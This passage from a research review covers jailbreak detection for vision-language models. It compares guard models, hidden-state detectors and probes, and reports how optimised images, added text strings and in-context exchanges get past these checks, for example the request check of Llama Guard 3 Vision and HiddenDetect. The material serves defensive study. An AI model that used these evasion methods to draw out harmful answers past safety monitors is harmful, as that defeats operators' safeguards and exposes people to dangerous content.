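| Image, without limit | Answer | 6% | 27% |
| Text added to the request | Request | 4% | 72% |
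| Text added to the request | Answer | 16% | 30% |
| Text added to the answer | Answer | 16% | 75% |

A barely visible change to the image usually defeated the request check. The answer check was much harder to defeat, and removing the limit on pixel changes helped the attacker very little. Only text added to the answer defeated it reliably, and an attacker would have to make the VLM end its harmful answer with a particular string.

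If the operator runs both checks, an image has to pass both. Chi and colleagues optimised against each check separately and did not report the rate of passing both, but it can't exceed the lower of the two separate rates, which is 27%. Because that figure comes from only 100 conversations, its uncertainty range is about 19% to 37%.

Two features of the test made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. The attacker knew the harmful answer in advance, whereas a real attacker would not see an answer that the guard had blocked. The images also only had to mislead the guard, because the harmful answers were already in the conversations. An image that also has to jailbreak a VLM should do worse at both tasks, but this experiment didn't measure by how much.

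Chi and colleagues therefore regard their results as a reasonable upper limit on the guard's vulnerability in practice. That is fair for this kind of attack, but a stronger optimisation method could still find images that this one missed, as happened with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors.

On text, adaptive GCG attacks got past HiddenDetect at least 96% of the time. Against the guard's request check, 72% got through, even though evading it was the attackers' only goal. The prompts and thresholds differed, so the gap between these figures means little. But a guard that reads only the request appears to have the same basic weakness as a hidden-state detector, and a guard that reads the answer has less of it.

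Chi and colleagues recommend running both checks, training the guard on adversarial examples, and adding a text-only filter. They also suggest restricting image uploads in safety-critical services.

Their test is almost two years old, and newer guards may be more robust, but general accuracy is not good evidence of that. Yu and colleagues report that ProGuard improved the detection of unfamiliar kinds of harm by 52.6%. This is useful when users raise new topics, but a guard that recognises them can still misclassify an image optimised against it.

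### Cost, delay and over-blocking

A separate guard model uses a lot of computation. In tests by Yeon and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 was larger than the 7-billion-parameter VLM it protected. Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that using a model of comparable capability to monitor every conversation could double the cost of the service. A hidden-state detector reuses values the protected model has already computed.

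Llama Guard 4 took 2.3 seconds per request, compared with 1.3 seconds for FlowGuard, which has to run the VLM three times. An operator can hide some of this delay by checking the request while the VLM starts its answer. Checking the answer is harder because the operator has to either hold back the text until it is complete, which users will notice, or check it in pieces as the VLM writes. If the operator checks it in pieces, some harmful text may reach the user before the guard stops it.

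Over-blocking depends heavily on the type of request. Yeon and colleagues measured the VLM's accuracy with each filter in place:

| Harmless test | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard | Hidden-state baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday image questions (VQAv2) | 79.4% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 68.4% |
| Blurred or badly framed photographs (VizWiz) | 56.2% | 55.1% | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Sensitive but harmless requests (MOSSBench) | 82.1% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 58.2% |

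Llama Guard 4 hardly affected ordinary questions, where it did better than FlowGuard. On sensitive requests it lowered the VLM's score by 7.3 points, which means it blocked about 9% of the requests the VLM would have handled correctly. The choice between the two filters therefore depends partly on the service. The guard would have little effect on a shopping assistant but might block a good number of legitimate requests to a service for nurses or crime reporters.

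An attacker may also want a guard to over-block. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack that makes multimodal guards, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, flag safe inputs as unsafe. Someone who can get other people's harmless requests blocked can disrupt a service, and may push its operator to loosen the guard's threshold. Chi and colleagues considered this kind of attack in 2024 but thought it did not seem useful to an attacker.

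Open weights help attackers study a guard, as the pixel tests show. An operator can respond by fine-tuning a private version, and can replace the guard without changing the VLM. An attacker could still optimise images against the public version and hope they work on the private one. The Llama Guard 3 Vision tests don't measure how often that would succeed.

### Combining internal probes with separate classifiers

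In 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported on systems that combine internal and external checks. The internal check is a probe, a small classifier trained on the protected model's hidden states. It is closely related to the hidden-state detectors that learn from labelled examples.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads every layer of Claude, and it did worse when it read fewer. It updates its score as the model writes, so it can react to an answer that starts harmlessly and turns harmful. On about 7,000 recorded attempts by human testers to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

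The likely reason is that the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to a classifier therefore helped more than adding a second classifier, even though Anthropic had trained the probe and the classifiers on the same kind of data. However, these tests used recorded attacks that no one had designed to fool both the probe and the classifier.

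The final system uses the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it needed about one fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads everything. Human testers attacked it in roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, meaning a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. An earlier system without the probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts.

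The vulnerability rate fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, which Cunningham and colleagues present as the best robustness of all their systems. The new rate is based on one event, which is too few to support that ranking. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the rates of all the older systems. Expert testers outside the main programme broke the earlier system completely, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

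Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. For the separate classifiers, they prompted Gemini models to classify the requests. The table compares the probe they chose for further tests with two of these classifiers.

| Detector | Attacks missed: requests rewritten as stories | Attacks missed: known jailbreaks | False alarms on harmless security questions |
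|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 11% | 7% |

The probe and the classifiers had different weaknesses, which again favours using both. Sending only the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. The story rewrites came from another Gemini model and were not optimised against the detectors, so they are a mild test. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

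To save money, both systems run the separate classifier only on requests the probe flags. An attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier, which weakens the argument that an attacker has to fool two models. Anthropic sets the probe's threshold low, so the probe sends the classifier about a hundred times as much traffic as the system refuses. An attacker would therefore have to make the request look quite ordinary to the probe, which may be difficult without access to Claude's weights.

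An attacker with the weights of an open VLM would be in a stronger position, because they could adjust the input to evade a known score, as attackers did with HiddenDetect. An operator worried about such attackers would have to run the guard on every conversation, with no savings in compute. The Anthropic and Google results don't show how well the combination would work on images, since both groups report tests on text requests.

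## Whether a harmful answer can come without the refusal signal

A detector that reads refusal signals can catch only jailbreaks that produce them. Whether attackers can evade it therefore depends partly on what a model has to compute before it gives a harmful answer. Work since 2025 suggests that refusing a request and recognising it as harmful are partly separate processes, and that a model can recognise harm while showing little sign of refusing. This weakens the case for detectors that read refusal, but it supports detectors that read harm recognition only if the model needs that recognition to give a useful answer, which is harder to measure.

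### What evasion costs the attacker

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score in the final layer is above 10, and a detector flags a request when the score in the middle layers is above 6. A forbidden request put plainly scores 14 in the middle layers and 12 in the final one, so the model refuses. An ordinary jailbreak scores 9 and then 4, so the model answers but the detector flags the request. Jiang and colleagues reported this pattern, in which jailbreaks delay and shrink the refusal signal but do not eliminate it. To evade the detector, an attacker has to push the middle score from 9 to below 6. A weaker tendency to refuse should, if anything, make an answer more likely, so evading the detector should also help the attacker get an answer.

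Suppose instead that the detector measures a harm signal, meaning how closely a hidden state resembles those of harmful requests. If that signal triggers refusals, lowering it helps the attacker avoid both detection and refusal. If the model uses the same information to work out what the user wants, lowering it makes the answer less useful, so the attacker has to balance usefulness against stealth. The signal might also affect neither refusals nor the model's understanding of the request, in which case the attacker can remove it without making the answer less useful.

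Whether a harmful answer can come without the refusal signal probably depends on whether the hidden state represents harm as a topic or as a judgement that the request is wrong. To explain how to forge a passport, a model has to represent passports and forgery, but it has no obvious need to represent that the request is wrong. A detector that relies on the topic would be hard to evade without ruining the answer, but it would also flag a border officer who asks how to spot forgeries. A detector that relies on the judgement would avoid that false alarm, but an attacker might be able to suppress the judgement and still get the answer. This is reasoning about the task, not a measured result.

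### Harm and refusal in text models

The most direct evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately comes from text models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole input in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The last token of the whole input belongs to the fixed markers the software adds after the instruction. The model can use the entire instruction at both positions.

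The group averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it answered. It then compared these averages with the hidden states of harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the answered harmful requests were still mostly closer to the harmful average, and the refused harmless ones were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the whole input, the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmless average, and the refused harmless ones were closer to the harmful average. Removing the closing markers also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2.

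To test whether the models use these signals, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harm direction and a refusal direction, each the difference between two averages, and added them separately to the hidden states of harmless requests. Both made the models refuse more often. On Llama 3, the harm direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harm direction had much less effect on the other two models.

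In a further test, the group followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer was "No", which sounds like a refusal. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm direction therefore changes how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether it declines.

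Jailbreak templates and text strings added by an optimiser generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harm signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasion, which rephrases a request to make it sound justified, sometimes reversed the harm signal as well.

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which compares a request with the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They tested it against Llama Guard 3, a text-only guard model. The first four columns of results show the share of harmful requests each detector caught, and the last shows how often each one flagged harmless requests that the protected model had wrongly refused.

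| Protected model | Detector | Added strings | Persuasion | Templates | Plain requests the model answered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100% | 42% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76% | 46% | 16% |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91% | 65% | 100% | 59% | 22% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 7% | 50% | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100% | 75% | 54% | 55% | 8% |
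| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 18% | 91% | 59% | 50% |

Latent Guard did well for a detector built from 200 examples. It caught most of the jailbreaks that had defeated the model's own refusals, so the hidden states contained evidence of harm that the answers did not reflect. But it missed between 25% and 58% of the persuasive prompts, all of which the model had accepted. In those cases the harm signal was on the harmless side of the threshold, even though nobody had designed the prompts to evade Latent Guard. This suggests that a model can comply without a strong harm signal. It is weaker evidence that the answers were harmful, because any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as acceptance, and some of those replies may have been useless.

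The group also fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harm and refusal signals hardly changed. This result shows that behaviour can change a great deal while the signals a detector might read stay almost the same, but it gives no reason to prefer one signal over the other.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They split the hidden states of the text models Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) into features and looked for those that influence refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The group called these refusal features and treated features specific to some categories, such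 as violence or drugs, as harm features.

Suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing a random set 100 times larger cut it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. In these models, recognition of harm comes before refusal and helps to cause it, so an attacker who weakens the harm signal should also weaken refusal. The labels should be treated with some caution, though, because the group found both sets by their link to refusal and would have missed any harm features not linked to it.

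The group then compared disguised harmful prompts with plain versions of the same requests that the models refused. The table shows how much less active each set of features was for the disguised prompts.

| Model | Outcome of the disguised prompt | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 | Jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
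| Llama 3.1 | Jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 | Jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

Successful jailbreaks reduced the activity of refusal features far more than failed ones did. In Llama, the harm features remained almost intact, which helps a detector that reads them. In Gemma, the harm features lost half their activity even though the jailbreaks were not designed to evade a detector. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues trace most of the large differences to the closing markers, where Zhao and colleagues found signals of refusal rather than harm.

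In another experiment, they trained small classifiers on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on successful jailbreaks. They wanted to know whether the classifiers tracked refusal, so they counted "harmless" as the correct label for a jailbreak. A classifier that used only the refusal features scored 85% on Gemma's jailbreaks and 66% on Llama's, so as a jailbreak detector it would have missed those same shares.

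A classifier with access to the whole hidden state labelled 48% of Gemma's jailbreaks and 97% of Llama's as harmful. The Llama result is weak evidence of detection, because a random control labelled 99% of the same jailbreaks as harmful. The test also included no harmless requests, so it could not show whether a classifier was flagging everything. The experiment gives better evidence that refusal features miss jailbreaks than that the full hidden state catches them.

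The distinction between harm and refusal representations also appears in multi-turn attacks. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the two as partially distinct and reports that harm directions separated the classes better than refusal-related directions in most settings.

### Images and video

In VLMs, the refusal signal seems to depend mainly on the text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with different combinations of images and questions. Five refused more than 90% of openly harmful questions, whatever the image. When a harmful image accompanied a harmless question, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. An attacker who moves the harmful part of a request into the image may therefore trigger only a weak refusal signal, even without optimising the image.

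Poor vision alone doesn't explain this, at least for video. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept video and found that they labelled the content of harmful videos with 81% to 96% accuracy. Yet when a harmful video came with a harmless-sounding question on the same subject, the models refused only 14% of the time on average and gave harmful answers 48% of the time. When the same videos came with an openly harmful question, the models refused 53% of the time.

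The group also measured how far each request's hidden states pointed towards refusal, using a direction calculated from other datasets. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Harmless text, no video | Harmful text, no video | Harmful video, harmless question | Harmful answers to the video request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.13 | 43% |
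| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −8.13 | 41.97 | 10.79 | 48% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 4.16 | 23.94 | 9.72 | 55% |
| InternVL3.5 | −19.29 | 3.69 | −0.16 | 49% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 18.17 | 30.88 | 20.70 | 36% |

All six models had a weaker refusal signal for the harmful video than for harmful text. In the two Qwen models, the signal was even weaker than for harmless text. A refusal-based detector with its threshold set on text would probably miss many of these videos. InternVL3.5 is an exception. Its score for the video was most of the way to its score for harmful text, so a detector might have caught those requests.

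The harmless text questions are an imperfect baseline. Qwen2-VL refused 91% of them, probably because they referred to a video it had not received, so the baseline may contain a refusal signal. The scores are also averages over 1,250 requests per condition, so they don't show whether the requests that drew harmful answers had the weakest signals.

When Zhang, Fu and colleagues instructed the models to describe the visual evidence and consider it before deciding whether to answer, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 48% to under 1%. The models evidently had enough information to refuse but needed a prompt to use it. The test used only harmful videos, so it did not measure how often the instruction would make a model refuse to answer about harmless videos.

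Attaching any image to a request may weaken refusal. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless and jailbreak images shift a request's hidden state in nearly the same direction in five VLMs. Of 63 requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused as text, it refused only 16% when a jailbreak image was attached. Subtracting the average shift caused by harmless images raised the refusal rate to 62%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 16%. Across three layers in each of the five models, subtracting the harmless-image shift worked clearly better than subtracting a random direction in 13 of 15 cases.

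The size of the effect depends on how refusals are counted. These figures come from looking for refusal words at the first step of the answer. By that method, 11% to 32% of the answers to requests with images counted as refusals before any correction, and subtracting the shift produced an average gain of 41 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers instead, it classified 81% to 95% as refusals before correction, and the average gain was only 8 points. A model can evidently begin without a refusal word and still decline or deflect, so a weak refusal signal at the first word doesn't prove that the answer is harmful. An attacker who only weakens that signal may get nothing useful.

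Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, manipulated refusal directly, though on harmless questions. They told Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision to answer only if the image clearly supported an answer. Qwen3-VL then declined 32% of everyday image questions, and Phi-3-Vision declined 44%. The researchers calculated a refusal direction from the difference between declined and answered questions. Weakening this direction inside the models cut the rates to 9% for Qwen3-VL and 33% for Phi-3-Vision, while strengthening it raised them to 45% and 50%. Changes to the later layers had the largest effect.

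Corrupting the image still changed the models' predictions when they declined to answer, so the visual information was still present. For Qwen3-VL on everyday questions, most of the recovered answers were right, as correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%. On GQA, a test of reasoning about objects and their relations, correct answers rose by 10 points but wrong ones rose by 13, so some of the abstentions had evidently been sensible.

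These experiments show that internal refusal directions can control whether a VLM answers, but they don't involve a detector. Also, the model may not use the same direction when it lacks information from the picture as when it refuses a harmful request. If the findings carry over to jailbreaks, they suggest that the late layers largely determine whether the model refuses. That would explain how an ordinary jailbreak can succeed while leaving a trace in the middle layers, where HiddenDetect does much of its monitoring.

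*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) found in preliminary tests on Qwen3-VL that some image-based requests produced a much weaker late-layer refusal signal than openly harmful images did. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found that internal directions that identified harmful combinations of image and text with an AUROC of up to 0.99 did not control whether the VLM refused them.

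Outside safety, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) similarly describes a direction in a language model that strongly separated made-up names from real ones but had almost no influence on the model's predictions.

If a harm signal plays no part in refusal, an ordinary jailbreak can suppress refusal without disturbing the signal, so a detector that reads the signal still catches the attack. But an attacker who targets the signal may be able to remove it without making the answer much worse, unless the model uses the signal to write the answer. The steering experiments on text and images mostly measured whether the model refused or how it classified a request. To test this kind of evasion, researchers would have to remove the harm signal and check whether the answers remain accurate and useful.

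### What follows for each kind of detector

None of the steering experiments attacked a jailbreak detector, so their implications for particular detectors are inferred. HiddenDetect looks the most vulnerable, because much of what it measures is refusal, which an attacker already wants to suppress. Its word list mixes refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with words for alarming topics, such as "criminal" and "illegal". An attacker should find the scores for the refusal words easier to lower. Scoring the two groups separately under an adaptive attack would test this.

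HiddenDetect also reads the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal of refusal rather than harm. Reading the last token of the user's question instead might capture more of the harm signal. In LLaVA, the image comes before the question, so the hidden state at that token can include information from the whole image. But Zhao and colleagues studied text models, and the best position in a VLM may differ.

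A trained detector cannot learn to tell harm from refusal if its training examples include only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Training on successful jailbreaks, and on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, would separate the two. This could also reduce false alarms, since Latent Guard flagged fewer wrongly refused harmless requests than Llama Guard 3 did on all three models.

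The argument that evasion would undermine the attack is stronger for JDJN than for most detectors, because the neurons JDJN reads appear to suppress refusal. An attacker who reduces their activity to evade JDJN may make the model refuse. The argument fails if other neurons can also suppress refusal, and JDJN's own adaptive test cannot rule that out.

MTK's trajectories are harder to classify. A safety-trained model would refuse most of its harmful examples, so closeness to them may partly measure refusal. In that case, an attacker who lowers the refusal signal also moves towards the harmless examples. Tracking the signal through every layer complicates the attack, but it doesn't make evading the detector conflict with getting a harmful answer.

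Yeon and colleagues claim that stealth and success conflict for attacks on FlowGuard. This is most plausible when the text alone would provoke a refusal. When a harmless question comes with a harmful picture, results on refusal in VLMs suggest that there is often little refusal to overcome, so the attacker may have a much smaller shift to hide.

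## Whether results on text attacks carry over to optimised images

Attackers evaded HiddenDetect by adding text to their requests. An attacker could try the same method on LLaVA, with an ordinary photograph attached or no image at all. A detector that fails against text attacks on a language model will therefore probably also fail on a VLM built from a similar model. A detector's success against text attacks is less likely to carry over, because an attacker on a VLM can also adjust the image. Both conclusions are inferences, because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on text models. Training Vicuna to handle images also changed its weights, so an attacker on LLaVA-1.6 would have to search for new strings.

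It is harder to judge how much the image input helps an attacker. Pixels are easier than words to adjust in small steps, but the changes must still work after processing that typed text does not go through.

### Small steps and large jumps

An attacker who adjusts pixels can follow the gradient in very small steps, checking the result after each one. Replacing a word changes the input vector by a large amount, so the gradient's prediction of the effect is often wrong and the attacker has to test many replacements.

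The difference between changing pixels and changing words matters more when the attacker has a second aim. Suppose an attacker has to lower a detector's score from 9 to below 6 while keeping the probability of a compliant opening above 80%. With pixels, the attacker might take 40 steps that each lower the score by about 0.1, adjusting whenever the probability drops. With words, one replacement might lower the score by 4 but cut the probability to 10%, while another keeps the probability but barely changes the score. There may be no single replacement that achieves both aims.

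An attacker can also adjust more values in an image than in added text. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each, or 338,688 numbers, while an added string usually has a few dozen words at most. HiddenDetect's score depends on only 14 layers of one token. This suggests that attackers have ample room to evade the detector by changing pixels, but that is an inference from the set-up, and nobody has measured what share of the images that evade it would also produce harmful answers.

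The available measurements are less one-sided. Qi and colleagues found that a text attack took about twelve times as much computation as an image attack, but they tested jailbreaking without a detector. When Chi and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision's check on requests, pixel changes and added text got past it at similar rates.

Yeon and colleagues compared text and image attacks on LLaVA-1.5, using attacks that did not target any detector. Without a defence, PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a text request, drew harmful answers 53% of the time, and APGD, which optimises pixels, did so 56% of the time. The simple hidden-state baseline reduced PAIR's success rate by 28% and APGD's by 37%. Llama Guard 4 reduced them by 88% and 83%, and FlowGuard by 78% and 89%. Overall, the optimised images were therefore no harder to catch, but the comparison is rough because PAIR, unlike APGD, does not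 use gradients.

### Obstacles that only images face

Limiting how much each pixel can change makes image jailbreaks less effective. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that image attacks on an undefended Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded 53% of the time when each pixel could change by about 3% of the brightness range, and 73% of the time when it could change by 25%. Users who upload their own images can usually ignore such a limit.

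The image encoder may also make attacks harder. Pixels affect the language model only through the encoder and adapter, so an attacker can reach only the hidden states that some image leads to, and these may not include the detector's blind spots. This is also an inference, and the encoder can help the attacker too. Jailbreak in Pieces, one of the attacks Yeon and colleagues tested, optimises an image to produce a chosen encoder output and pairs it with a generic text request. It succeeded 87% of the time on undefended LLaVA-1.5 and 42% of the time with the hidden-state baseline running. Many VLMs use public encoders, so an attacker might be able to make such images without the language model's weights.

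Resizing an image or compressing it in a format such as JPEG can remove fine patterns. For example, if an attacker alternately brightens and darkens the pixels in a row by 8 levels, halving the image's width averages each pair and cancels the changes. Brightening a whole patch by 8 levels would survive the resizing. Attackers who know how a service processes uploads can allow for this when optimising the image, but others may lose part of the effect. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues do not report whether the images in their detector tests survive resizing or compression.

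Two existing defences rely on related ideas, with mixed results. One, CIDER, removes noise from the image with a diffusion model and checks how much the image's meaning shifts. In Yeon and colleagues' tests, it cut the APGD attack's success rate from 56% to 13%, but it also cut LLaVA's accuracy on blurred or badly framed photographs from 56% to 35%. It also worked well on FigStep, an attack whose image is just typed text, so disrupting fragile pixel patterns can't explain all of its success.

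JailGuard alters the input several times, for instance by rotating the picture, and flags requests whose answers vary a lot. Hua and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.44 for it on Qwen2.5-VL, which is worse than guessing. Rotation changed the model's answers about ordinary photographs, which caused false alarms. JailGuard did not flag many requests with optimised images because the model consistently refused them. Those misses were harmless, but JailGuard also missed attacks that consistently succeeded despite the changes.

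An attacker without the target model's weights has to make the image on a substitute model. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues optimised images on MiniGPT-4 and used them on two commercial models, inside prompts that also contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 47% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 16% and 20% without the examples. Larger pixel changes raised the rate on GPT-5.4 from 40% to 54% over the range tested, but the comparison did not include unaltered images. It also did not include a hidden-state detector, so it does not show whether an image made on a substitute model can evade one.

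### A detector attacked through images

The most detailed figures on attackers who used images to target a detector come from the same study, published in September 2026. It concerns in-context jailbreaks, where the attacker puts invented exchanges before the real request. In these exchanges, the assistant complies with harmful requests, which encourages the model to do the same. In the image version, the attacker also optimises the pictures in the exchanges and in the request.

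Zhang, Mistry and colleagues treat each exchange as evidence that moves the model towards a safe or a harmful mode of answering:

log-odds of the harmful mode = starting bias + evidence from harmful exchanges − evidence from safe exchanges

In an invented example, a starting bias of −2 and harmful evidence of 4 give log-odds of 2, or an 88% probability of the harmful mode. Evidence of 2.5 from safe exchanges lowers the log-odds to −0.5, or a 38% probability. The group's defence therefore adds exchanges that show safe behaviour, such as refusals.

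A detector decides when to add the safe exchanges. It is a small classifier built on CLIP, and it does not read the protected VLM's hidden states. The group trained it on 520 harmful requests written by GPT-5 and 520 harmless image questions. When its score is low, the VLM answers as usual, and when the score is high, the system refuses. For scores in between, the system adds the exchanges and lets the VLM answer.

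In the adaptive test, attackers optimised their inputs to jailbreak the VLM and to lower the classifier's score. The paper calls this a black-box attack but does not specify whether the attackers had access to the classifier's scores, a copy of the classifier or a substitute for it. The table shows how often image attacks led to a harmful answer.

| Protected model | No defence | Defence, detector not targeted | Defence, detector targeted | Hardened detector, targeted |
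|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.6% | 33.9% | 61.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.9% | 31.6% | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.9% | 24.4% | 46.4% | 39.8% |
| Kimi-VL | 51.3% | 24.5% | 47.3% | 40.5% |

On Qwen3-VL-4B, the attack success rate rose steadily from 31.57% to 59.11% as the attackers' budget for changes grew from 0 to 16. At the largest budget, the defence lost about 85% of its original benefit there, and between 66% and 85% across all five models. The hardened detector lowered the rate on Qwen3-VL-4B to 51.49%, recovering only part of the loss. The paper does not explain how the group hardened the detector or report how many harmless requests the new version flags.

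The paper gives no units for the budget, so its meaning is unclear, but it probably covers extra changes made to evade the detector. At a budget of 0, the attack succeeds exactly as often as it does against the defended model in the ordinary tests, where each pixel could already change by about 6% of the brightness range, so 0 cannot mean an untouched image. If the budget uses the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, 16 would allow another 6%.

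Extra changes can also make the jailbreak itself stronger, so evasion may not explain the entire rise. However, raising the pixel limit from 6% to 13% in the undefended tests increased success on Qwen3-VL-4B by only six points, compared with 28 in the adaptive test, so most of the rise probably comes from misleading the classifier.

These figures count harmful answers from the whole system, which answers many requests that the classifier scores as suspicious, so they are not quite undetected success rates. On Qwen3-VL-8B, before attackers targeted the classifier, only 0.3% of image attacks scored low enough to go through untouched. Another 25.1% led to refusals, and the remaining 74.6% got the safe exchanges. Nearly all of the 25.6% that succeeded had therefore scored above the lower threshold. Refusing every request above that threshold would have stopped them, but would also have blocked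 more harmless requests.

The same breakdown gives some evidence against the assumption, in the formula used by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, that detection and success are independent. With the safe exchanges switched off and refusals left on, image attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 46.8% of the time, down from 57.7%. Refusing 25.1% of attempts therefore lowered the success rate by only 10.9 percentage points. If the two measurements cover the same attempts, about 43% of the refused attacks would have worked, compared with 62% of the others.

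The classifier thus detected the weaker attacks more easily. Multiplying the two rates gives 43.2% undetected success, but the actual rate was 46.8%. This method also underestimated undetected success for text attacks, by about three points, and for mixed attacks, by about seven. The gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they are all in the same direction. This classifier does not use a refusal signal, so the result may not hold for HiddenDetect.

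The study also attacked the classifier through text, but it adjusted the continuous vectors that represent words instead of choosing different words. Its results therefore can't show whether words are harder to optimise than pixels. Success on Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 29% to 55%, almost the same increase as for images. A user who can only type could not carry out this attack directly. The paper also reports text results for commercial models, whose interfaces accept words, but does not explain how the altered vectors reached them.

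Attacks that adjusted both the image and the text worked best on all five models. On Qwen3-VL-4B, they reached 62%, three points higher than attacks that adjusted only the image. An operator who tests only one input at a time may therefore slightly underestimate the risk.

### JailDAM and the limits of a separate encoder

JailDAM, another detector for VLMs, also takes its signals from CLIP. Hua and colleagues describe it as using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The autoencoder learns from harmless requests only, so a request that it rebuilds badly is unusual and may be an attack. JailDAM needs no jailbreak examples and no access to the protected model's hidden states.

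Its published scores vary widely, even on benchmarks with the same names:

| Test | AUROC in Hua and colleagues' paper | AUROC in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' paper, on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.913 | 0.612 |
| FigStep pictures | 0.961 | 0.671 |
| JailBreakV | 0.947 | 0.598 |

Both papers used harmless questions from MM-Vet. Hua and colleagues followed JailDAM's original procedure, training on 80% of MM-Vet and testing on the rest, so the harmless test questions closely resembled the training data. This may explain part of the gap, since JailDAM did much worse when they added harmless requests from new domains. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also found that JailDAM flagged 27% of harmless but alarming image requests with LLaVA and 21% with Qwen-VL.

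The problem extends beyond JailDAM. Hua and colleagues built a simple outlier detector on FLAVA, a separate model that represents images and text together, and it reached an AUROC of 0.977 under JailDAM's procedure. On their broader mix of text and image requests, two classifiers built on FLAVA scored only 0.598 and 0.617, while detectors that used LLaVA's own middle layers scored above 0.96. For ordinary attacks, these results favour reading hidden states.

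None of these scores comes from images made to evade JailDAM. The closest comparison is the classifier that Zhang, Mistry and colleagues attacked, because it also depends on CLIP. Their results suggest that JailDAM would also become much less effective, but the size of the drop could differ because the two detectors learn from different data.

CLIP may also be a poor choice for an operator who wants a detector independent of the protected model, because LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder for its images. An attacker who optimises pixels against LLaVA does so through a network closely related to the detector's, so images that mislead LLaVA may be more likely to affect the detector. This is an inference from the design, and the result would depend on how similar the two encoders are.

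### Tests run and not run

The next table shows which studies optimised inputs against a detector. "Guard model" means a separate guard tested against attackers with the same knowledge and aims. "None found" is weaker than "no", because a result may exist in an appendix or another paper.

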